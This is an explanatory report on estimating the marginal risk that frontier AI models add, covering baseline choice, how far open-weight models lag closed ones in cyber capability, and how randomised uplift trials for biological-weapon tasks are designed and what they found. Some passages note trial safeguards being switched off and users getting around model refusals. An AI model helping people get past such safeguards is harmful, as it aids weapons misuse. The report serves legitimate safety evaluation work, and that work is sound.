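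Both baselines are useful. With a pre-AI baseline, an analyst can estimate how much AI has added in total since a fixed date, which a government needs to know when deciding whether the total has become too high. Because the reference point doesn't move, a long run of small increases remains visible. With a post-AI baseline, the analyst can estimate how much one more release would add.

The AI of 2023 fails the first test as a counterfactual for a single release, because people in late 2026 have better models and would still have them if one company held back one model. The Frontier Model Forum also objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023, for example, an analyst who doesn't account for this will attribute its effect on risk to AI.

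A 2023 baseline is also hard to use in practice. Developers regularly retire closed models, so an analyst may be unable to run the ones from 2023, although open-weight models such as Llama 2 are still available. The date is vague too. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a baseline fixed in January of that year is quite different from one fixed in December, and neither is literally free of AI.

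Chen and Alaga recommend that developers say which type of baseline they use, reveal more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Naming the baseline type would take almost no effort. A developer could also publish the numbers for both baselines, which would give readers more information than either number alone. In the example above, these would be +6 against the models of 2023 and 0 against the competitor's model.

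### The developer's previous model

The developer's own previous model is the easiest post-AI baseline to use, because the developer has all the old test results and can run the same tests again. The UK's AI Safety Institute made a similar comparison in 2024 between an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the earlier one. Such a comparison helps a developer decide whether an update needs a new round of testing or whether the existing safeguards are enough.

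The old model works as a baseline only if people would otherwise keep using it. Many would instead switch to a competitor's newer model, and the comparison then exaggerates both the risk and the benefit the update adds. It exaggerates them further if the developer would have improved the old model anyway.

### Open-weight models and the gpt-oss comparison

An open-weight baseline helps a developer decide whether to publish its own weights. It also helps show how much benefit a closed model's safeguards provide, since people blocked by those safeguards can use an open-weight model instead. To get the data, the developer has to test other developers' models as thoroughly as its own, which takes a lot of work.

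OpenAI did part of that work before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested a worst-case version of the model, which they had made as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They gave more weight to the comparison with existing models than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because OpenAI could not intervene after this release. They compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

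| Compared with | gpt-oss in biology | gpt-oss in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's four tests and behind on the rest; about level on outside tests | Never ahead |
| Open-weight models | Roughly level with the best on two of the four, slightly ahead on one, clearly ahead on one | No comparison |
| Human experts | Ahead on some written questions, behind on finding errors in laboratory protocols | No comparison |

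On the outside tests, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio helped to run, gpt-oss also scored about three to five points higher on average than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download, but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

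The comparison with o3 had a different purpose from the one with open-weight models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. A model weaker than o3 would presumably be below the threshold too. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to set an upper limit on what an attacker might get out of the public version. The version they tested was not a real alternative because the public could not use it.

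The comparison with open-weight models was uneven because Wallace and colleagues had prepared a worst-case version only of their own model. That makes the other models look weaker than they could be and gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer error. A company that tested its rivals' models more thoroughly than its own would make its own model look safer by comparison. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss without web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out too late for the outside tests, and some of the margins of error were several points wide. Wallace and colleagues thought the marginal risk was small but warned that developers should also consider absolute risk.

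People might not switch to an alternative model even if it scores equally well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both from 2026, can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. If this is right, an analyst who relied on scores in early 2025 would have overestimated the alternative and underestimated what closed models added.

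### A competitor's closed model

A company may want to know whether its strict safeguards achieve anything when a rival offers a similar model with weaker ones, and several companies' policies allow for this comparison. To make it, the company needs to know what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Williams and colleagues explain that both are hard to find out because companies keep some safeguards secret, other safeguards don't show in a model's behaviour, and published test results may not be comparable. Even a company's own models can be hard to classify. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them.

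A company that counts a rival's closed model equally in its baselines for risk and benefit will get at least one of them wrong, because the model is more available to some users than to others. A clinic that wants translations can sign up for it today, so it belongs in the baseline for benefit. The rival's safeguards may block an attacker's request, or the rival may close the attacker's account, so the model counts in the baseline for risk only to the extent that those safeguards fail.

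Switching between models is usually easy, but people with bad intentions may pick the best-known model even if a lesser-known one would help them more. If the well-known model then loses its safeguards, the risk rises even though an equally dangerous model was already available. Some people may also accomplish more with two models than with either alone. A rival can withdraw or tighten a closed model at any time, so this baseline may change while the decision based on it is still in effect.

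### How far open-weight models lag

An alternative that doesn't exist yet may exist in a few months, so a baseline needs a date. If open-weight models will match a new closed model after some delay, the release brings the capability forward by that delay:

Harm brought forward = extra harm per year × lag in years

Suppose a new closed model would lead to 12 extra deaths a year, and that these deaths would happen anyway once an equally capable open-weight model came out. If the open-weight model comes out four months later, the closed model's release adds 4 deaths, and if it comes out seven months later, the release adds 7. An analyst who ignored the coming open-weight model would count 12 deaths every year indefinitely, while one who treated it as already available would count none.

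The range of four to seven months comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The low end comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. On these, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The high end comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On one of these, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

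Cost would not have stopped anyone from switching from the closed models to open-weight ones. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals were hardly an obstacle either.

Other groups measure the lag differently. Epoch AI, a research organisation, merges many benchmarks into one index of general capability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch's cyber version of this index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an older estimate, which Epoch made in 2024. The newest cyber result is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to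 Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026).

| Source | Open-weight models | Domain | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, cited by Özcan and colleagues | Up to 2024 | General, varying by task | 5 to 22 |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
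| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 at release, 3 by 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best US model | General | 6 |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 |

In the 2026 figures, the best open-weight models are two to four months behind in general capability and four to seven months behind in cyber skills. It is less clear that the lag in general capability has been shrinking, because by Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days.

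A model that is only a few months behind can also be much less capable. Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when its weights were released in the summer of 2026. British and American government testers had just examined its hacking ability for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

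The likely reason is that closed models had just improved very quickly. Two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, so even a three-month lag meant a large difference in capability. But the gap soon closed. By December, AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

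There is less evidence for biology. On the outside tests, the worst-case version of gpt-oss roughly matched o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, but it mostly trailed o3 on OpenAI's own tests. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so an analyst who uses the cyber lag to estimate the biology lag should at least give a wide range.

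A developer about to publish the best open-weight model needs to estimate instead how long it would take somebody else to publish one as good. Raschka finds that the best US open-weight model is about three months behind Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had kept the weights private, the public might have waited roughly that long for a replacement, or less if another Chinese company was close behind.

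All these lags were measured while companies were releasing their closed models, and nobody knows how long they would be otherwise. Open-weight developers can learn from closed models, for example by training on their answers. If this helps them a lot, withholding a closed model would also slow its imitators, so releasing it brings the capability forward by more than the measured lag. But customers who couldn't buy the model would pay rival developers instead, and the extra revenue might help those rivals catch up sooner.

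Defenders can also lose time to prepare if a company holds a model back. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a period when people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If no company released the closed model, defenders might first get those abilities from an open-weight model, on the same day as attackers.

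## Designing an uplift experiment

Once an analyst has chosen a baseline, a randomised trial can measure how much better people do with the model than with the baseline alone. Researchers recruit people, randomly assign them to an arm with the AI or an arm without it, give both arms the same task and compare the results. Because assignment is random, the two arms should be alike on average in skill, motivation and other traits. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't gives much weaker evidence, because the users may have been more able to begin with.

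*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines and a reporting template for such trials. Researchers should be able to say how much a certain kind of AI access changed a certain outcome in a certain population over a stated period, compared with a stated counterfactual. Most design decisions specify one part of that claim.

### Who takes part

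The people safety researchers most want to study, such as would-be terrorists, will not volunteer. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies, and the interviewees described having to use stand-ins such as students.

Researchers can at least define the stand-ins precisely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for participants. For biology, they needed at least one college course in a subject like microbiology but could not have finished a degree in the field. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527.

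A model will seem to add nothing if participants know so little that nearly everyone fails with or without it, or so much that nearly everyone succeeds without it. Even when participants are well chosen, the results apply only to similar people. A model might help first-year students only a little but help people with a biology degree a lot.

Researchers must also decide whether to randomise individuals or groups. If they randomise individuals, students may share what a chatbot told them with classmates in the control arm, who then get some of the benefit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) randomised whole courses, mainly so that everyone in a class had equal access, but this also limits sharing. Randomising groups lowers precision. The trial's 7,200 students provide less information than 7,200 unrelated people would, because students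 in the same class have the same teacher and tend to do well or badly together.

### The control arm

The control arm serves as the counterfactual, so the baseline is whatever resources its participants can use, even if the researchers intended a different one.

Amazon's control group had a traditional search engine. The AI developer Reflection instead gave its control group an existing AI model in a small trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices had five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus, some with Reflection's new model, Beam, and the others with Kimi K3, an open-weight model. This comparison suits a question about marginal risk, since people could already use Kimi K3. But nobody in the trial worked without a model, so it could not show whether either model was better than the internet. Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither offers novices material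 uplift.

An "internet only" control arm can now mean two different baselines, because search results include AI answers. If researchers leave those answers on, they measure what the model adds to ordinary search today, which is close to a post-AI baseline, while blocking them gives something closer to a pre-AI baseline. The same model will usually show less uplift when the answers are left on. In a series of such trials, uplift could even fall from year to year because search engines were improving, while the models became more dangerous. Blocking the answers doesn't fully remove AI from the control arm, because many ordinary web pages now contain AI-written text.

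*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial that the research group Active Site ran in 2025 with 153 novices in a real laboratory. To keep AI away from the control arm, the researchers supplied its laptops and used firewalls on the laptops and the network to block chatbots and AI search answers. Participants could read online forums but not post, and they had no email or messaging. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, relied more on trust. They told controls to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI answers, and logged all use of the models on their own platform. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, researchers looked at screenshots and compared the human experts' answers with AI models' answers to check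 that the experts had worked unaided.

None of these methods stops someone from asking a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, points out that patients in the control arm of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone can use a commercial AI model after hours. So researchers also try to measure cheating. In Active Site's exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The true number may be higher, since people who cheat don't always admit it. Some of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay.

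Contamination lowers the measured uplift below its true value. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, and a fifth of the controls secretly use it. The control arm's success rate rises to 6 per cent, and the measured uplift falls from five percentage points to four. Removing those controls from the analysis can introduce a new bias, because they may have been the most determined or the ones struggling most. The guidelines recommend comparing all participants by the arm they were assigned to, and adjusting for cheating only as a check.

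### The AI arm, training and pay

The researchers have to decide which models the AI arm can use and whether to leave the safeguards on. A trial with safeguards tests the product that customers get, while one without them measures what people could do if the safeguards failed, which matters more for an open-weight release. Active Site turned off the filters that block dangerous requests.

Researchers also have to decide whether to use the same model throughout the trial. A fixed version makes it clear what the trial tested, but companies can change a hosted model without telling anyone. An expert in Paskov and colleagues' study saw a model start refusing far more requests even though its name stayed the same. Active Site instead gave participants new models from three companies as they were released, including GPT-5 partway through the trial. This is closer to real life, but the result is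 an average over a changing set of tools.

People who have never used a chatbot may get little out of one. A trial with untrained participants shows how much a model helps people now, while one with skilled participants better indicates how much it might help a few years after release. If only the AI arm gets training, researchers can't separate the effect of the training from that of the model. Active Site gave everyone the same four-hour course before randomising. Even so, 40 per cent of the AI arm never uploaded a photograph of their work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, suggests in its lessons from the trial that photographs might have helped them work out what was going wrong. A low result can therefore mean that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or that participants used it badly.

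A real attacker badly wants to succeed, while a student paid by the hour may not care. Bonuses for success would make participants try harder, but they would also give controls a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing their written tasks by the hour with no bonus, so they had little to gain from cheating. Controls who know they were not given the AI may give up, which exaggerates the uplift, or work harder to show they can manage without it, which understates it.

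### The task and the outcome

A task can be a written plan, an exercise on a computer or work in a laboratory. Participants in Amazon's study wrote attack plans, which experts graded but nobody carried out. Written plans are cheap to test and can cover steps such as buying materials and avoiding the police, but a good plan may fail if the person carrying it out lacks practical skill. Active Site tested laboratory skills, using harmless materials for tasks that resemble making a virus, but did not test whether participants could buy the materials.

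Small details of the task can remove the uplift. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants a paper describing the method they needed, and the two arms scored about the same. AI might have helped most with finding that paper. A trial that finds no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on other routes.

Under the guidelines, researchers should name a single primary outcome before they start. A trial that compares 12 outcomes in each of four subgroups makes 48 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent level, two or three of them will look significant by chance even if the AI has no effect. Active Site's primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

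Gupta and colleagues measured many outcomes but set a strict rule for counting uplift. The improvement had to be at least a tenth of the scale and statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It also had to appear both when people used AI to write a plan from scratch and when they used it on a second day to revise a plan they had written without it. The revision test compares people with themselves, which removes differences in ability. However, no group spent a second day revising without AI, so some of the gain may have come from the extra day. Requiring both results guards against this, but a model that helps only people who start from scratch would be judged safe.

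### Blinding

In a drug trial, a placebo keeps patients from knowing which treatment they got. A chatbot has no placebo, so participants know whether they have the chatbot, and their expectations can affect how well they perform. Reflection could hide the models' names only because both of its arms used a model.

Researchers can still blind the people who judge the results. In Active Site's trial, two coordinators collected samples labelled with random codes and mixed the two arms together before anyone tested them. The experts who graded Amazon's plans weren't told which ones had involved AI, but they may have been able to guess. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer and more often formatted as step-by-step lists. Laboratory outcomes avoid this problem when a machine measures them, for example by counting living cells.

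### How many people a trial needs

The sample has to be large enough to show the smallest effect that would matter. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and p̄ is their average, the number of people needed in each arm is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so a model with no effect would produce a false alarm in one trial out of twenty. The 0.842 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, the two terms in the brackets are 0.730 and 0.312. The square of their sum is 1.086, and dividing that by 0.05² gives about 435 people per arm.

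| Success without AI | Success with AI | Significance level | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 5% | 76 |
| 20% | 40% | 5% | 82 |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 6% (a fifth of controls cheat) | 10% | 5% | 721 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 738 |

A doubling is much harder to detect when success is rare. Active Site planned its trial for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, and about 75 people per arm would have been plenty to detect that difference. But only about 6 per cent of participants finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Most uplift studies are no larger; the median among the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees was 110 participants in total.

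The last row of the table uses the 0.5 per cent significance level, which the guidelines recommend for new claims about AI because early mistakes could set bad precedents. That is sensible for a claim that AI makes workers more productive. But in a safety test, missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm, and a stricter level makes a miss more likely unless the sample is also larger.

### What an insignificant result means

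Suppose a trial has 76 people per arm, and 4 succeed without AI and 8 with it. The success rate doubles, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 14. The data would therefore fit a model that more than tripled the success rate, even though a company could correctly report "no significant uplift".

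If the true success rates were 5 per cent without AI and 10 per cent with it, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in five. When it did, the estimated effect would usually be too large. For example, if 4 people in the control arm succeeded, at least 12 in the AI arm would have to succeed for the difference to be significant. That is three times as many, when the true rate is only twice as high.

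To show that a model adds little, a company needs a confidence interval for the uplift that lies entirely below the level it considers dangerous. If that level is five percentage points, the control group's success rate is 5 per cent and the model has no effect, the trial needs about 300 people per arm for an 80 per cent chance of producing such an interval.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical power and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators don't yet need yes-or-no answers from them. Detailed observation is a good use of a study with ten people. But Amazon used its results to answer a yes-or-no question, whether a model needed more safeguards before release.

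When almost nobody finishes a task, researchers can learn more from the same participants by recording how far each one got. Active Site set an easier milestone for each task and divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, which revealed differences that did not appear in final success. But getting further does not necessarily mean more risk, because one impossible step at the end would make all the earlier progress harmless.

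A Bayesian model gives probabilities instead of a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". In the example above, the probability that AI helped is about 87 per cent, assuming every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand. Hong and colleagues used a more complex model that combined all five of their tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. Combining tasks makes the estimate more precise if AI affects them in similar ways, but the estimate is misleading if AI helps a lot with one task and not at all with another. They turned to this method after the main results proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than an analysis they had planned.

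### Pre-registration

Researchers who have seen their data can usually find some analysis that gives the answer they want. To prevent this, they publish the outcome they will measure, the sample size and the statistical test before the trial starts. They can still change the plan for a good reason, provided they don't yet know the results. After its trial ended, Active Site lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because it had given participants too little material to reach that figure. The analysts did not yet know who had been in which arm, so they could not have picked the new threshold to favour either.

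METR also recommends registering predictions. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 per cent of Active Site's controls and 27 per cent of its AI users to finish the core tasks, so the low rates in both arms were surprising. People can also say in advance what a result would mean. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift.

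### Release dates and cheaper tests

A company typically has between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to release, so it can't wait for a trial like Active Site's. A four-person team spent more than a year setting that trial up. Participants finished in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial alone. By the time results like these come out, many people have stopped using the models tested.

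Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, and METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. METR thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such trials well. Researchers can sometimes measure benefits more cheaply, because companies often give a new product to some customers before others. If the order is unrelated to the customers' abilities, researchers can compare the two groups without recruiting anyone.

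Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model in time for its release. METR therefore proposes running a large trial about twice a year, using benchmarks in between, and judging from the trials how far to trust the benchmarks. The proposal covers only releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening a closed model's safeguards if the next trial goes badly, which isn't possible once the company has published the model's weights.

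Benchmarks usually test the model alone, and Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. A high benchmark score may therefore overstate what a novice can do with the model today. The gap could close as people get better at using AI or as companies build easier tools, and then the same score would imply more uplift than it does now. To learn how benchmark scores translate into uplift, researchers would need several trials with models of different strengths, and they would still have to guess how much uplift a model stronger than any of those would provide.

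## What the biology uplift studies found

Researchers have published roughly a dozen trials that compare people with and without AI on tasks relevant to biological weapons. People with AI usually did better on written questions and plans. In the laboratory, the gains were mostly small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Many of the trials had fewer than sixty participants, and nearly all tested models that are no longer the most capable.

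### The first trials, in early 2024

Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND published one of the first uplift studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in early 2024. They had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had one of two language models. Plans written with one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only plans, and plans written with the other scored slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND used the public versions of the models, and participants had trouble getting past the models' refusals.

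At about the same time, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than those with only the internet, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 points among the students. These differences weren't statistically significant either.

In both trials, the "internet only" group worked without AI, because AI-written answers were not yet a standard part of search results. Later trials could not easily match that baseline. But GPT-4 is far weaker than models anyone can now download, so we can infer little about today's risk from either result.

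### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory, at Active Site. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

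The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later task in measuring RNA. The success rates come from Active Site's summary of the trial, and the ratios come from Hong and colleagues.

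| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

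The last row shows the primary outcome, which four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without achieved. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, that arm would have had the higher success rate. The trial had too little statistical power for an outcome this rare, so the data are about as consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters as with AI multiplying it by two and a half.

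The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. AI users succeeded about six days earlier on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80 per cent against 62.5 per cent), but excluding dropouts may have biased that comparison.

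Results fell furthest short of the researchers' expectations on the DNA-joining task. When they planned the trial, they assumed that AI would raise the success rate from 58.5 to 85.5 per cent. Participants had to analyse genetic sequences and pick the right fragments, and the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users made their first request for materials sooner than the controls did, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones.

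The researchers' Bayesian model of all five tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86 per cent. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate is above 1 even though fewer AI users finished them, because the model also uses results from the tasks where AI users did better.

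At 21 of the 22 steps in the last four tasks, the share of participants who reached the step was also larger in the AI arm. The estimated probability that AI users tended to get further was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. This is the trial's best evidence that the models helped, but it is weaker than 21 separate successes would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

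Personal ability seems to have mattered about as much as AI. For growing cells, scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success. Access to AI multiplied the odds by about 1.8, based on the success rates in the table. The same people also tended to succeed at more than one task. Only people who had succeeded at growing cells could attempt virus production, so finishing the core tasks meant succeeding at both virus production and joining DNA. If those two successes had been unrelated, 2 to 3 per cent of participants would have managed both, but about 6 per cent did.

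A very large effect looks unlikely for these models and novices. The fivefold uplift that forecasters associated with a doubled risk of an outbreak is well outside the estimated range. It is less clear how far this result applies to a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a simplified DNA task and a virus that Active Site considers easier to make than influenza. They never had to buy anything or combine the steps into one project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help. The models were also mostly from the first half of 2025, since GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks left in the study. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

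### The Los Alamos pilot

The only other published laboratory trial with novices appears to be a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless protein that the body turns into insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

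Three of the five participants with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After second attempts, the paper reports four successes with o1 and three without, although its counts for the control group add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably reduced any difference between the groups.

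The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. In an early version, they used a ChatGPT model that could handle video and speech, but it kept directing people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and from SecureBio, found a much larger effect. They gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems that people can solve at a computer, some with several AI models and some with the internet alone. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to just over 17 per cent with it, or about three and a half times as high. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the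 number of successes divided by the number of failures in each group.

On a test of practical virology problems, the novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without. Experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22 per cent. Experts took four of the tests, and novices with AI outscored them on three. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25 per cent and experts 33 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison would favour the novices wherever the novices had more time.

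The sample is a bigger weakness. Six of the eight sets were written or multiple-choice questions, and the results for those come from ten people who alternated between working with AI and without it for two months. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general, and some participants in the study already had experience testing language models. Another 47 people with science and programming backgrounds did the two sets of longer coding tasks, usually one task each.

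The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49 per cent, nearly twice what novices scored with it. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21. However, a few participants had found some of those questions posted in full online, so the higher score may not show that the novices added anything.

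The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were 100 per cent confident, those with AI were right about 45 per cent of the time and the controls about 35 per cent. Someone who acts on such answers in a laboratory will waste a lot of work.

Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on and report that about 90 per cent of AI users didn't indicate any difficulty getting around them. They conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they counted people who didn't mention a problem and didn't test whether the models would have helped with an actual weapon.

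### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

The two larger trials gave people largely the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better AI in one trial can't be the main reason their results differed.

Part of the gap comes from measuring uplift as a ratio. More than half of Active Site's controls grew cells, so even an AI that guaranteed success could have multiplied their success rate by only 1.8. The gain on that task was about 14 percentage points, slightly more than the roughly 12 points that Zhang and colleagues found. But the other laboratory tasks had plenty of room for improvement, and AI changed their success rates by between −3 and +6 points.

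A written test also leaves out part of the novice's task, because an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right technical terms. A novice whose cells are dying has to see that something is wrong, decide which details matter and ask about them. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so asking more questions doesn't seem to have been enough.

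Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and participants in both arms of Active Site's study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users lowered their opinion of how much the models helped them, while the controls became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Mistakes also matter more in the lab than on a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A wrong choice of materials can ruin days of work, and a novice may not find out which choice was wrong.

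Many people who doubt that AI adds much biological risk point to the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn from experience and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much weight on it. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make a bomb. One man making an explosive is weak evidence about viruses, but the Active Site results give their argument some support. Growing cells is supposed to be a skill people learn from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the controls learned it from the internet. Joining DNA, where the models failed, depended more on analysing sequences correctly, which newer models are more likely to improve at than manual lab work.

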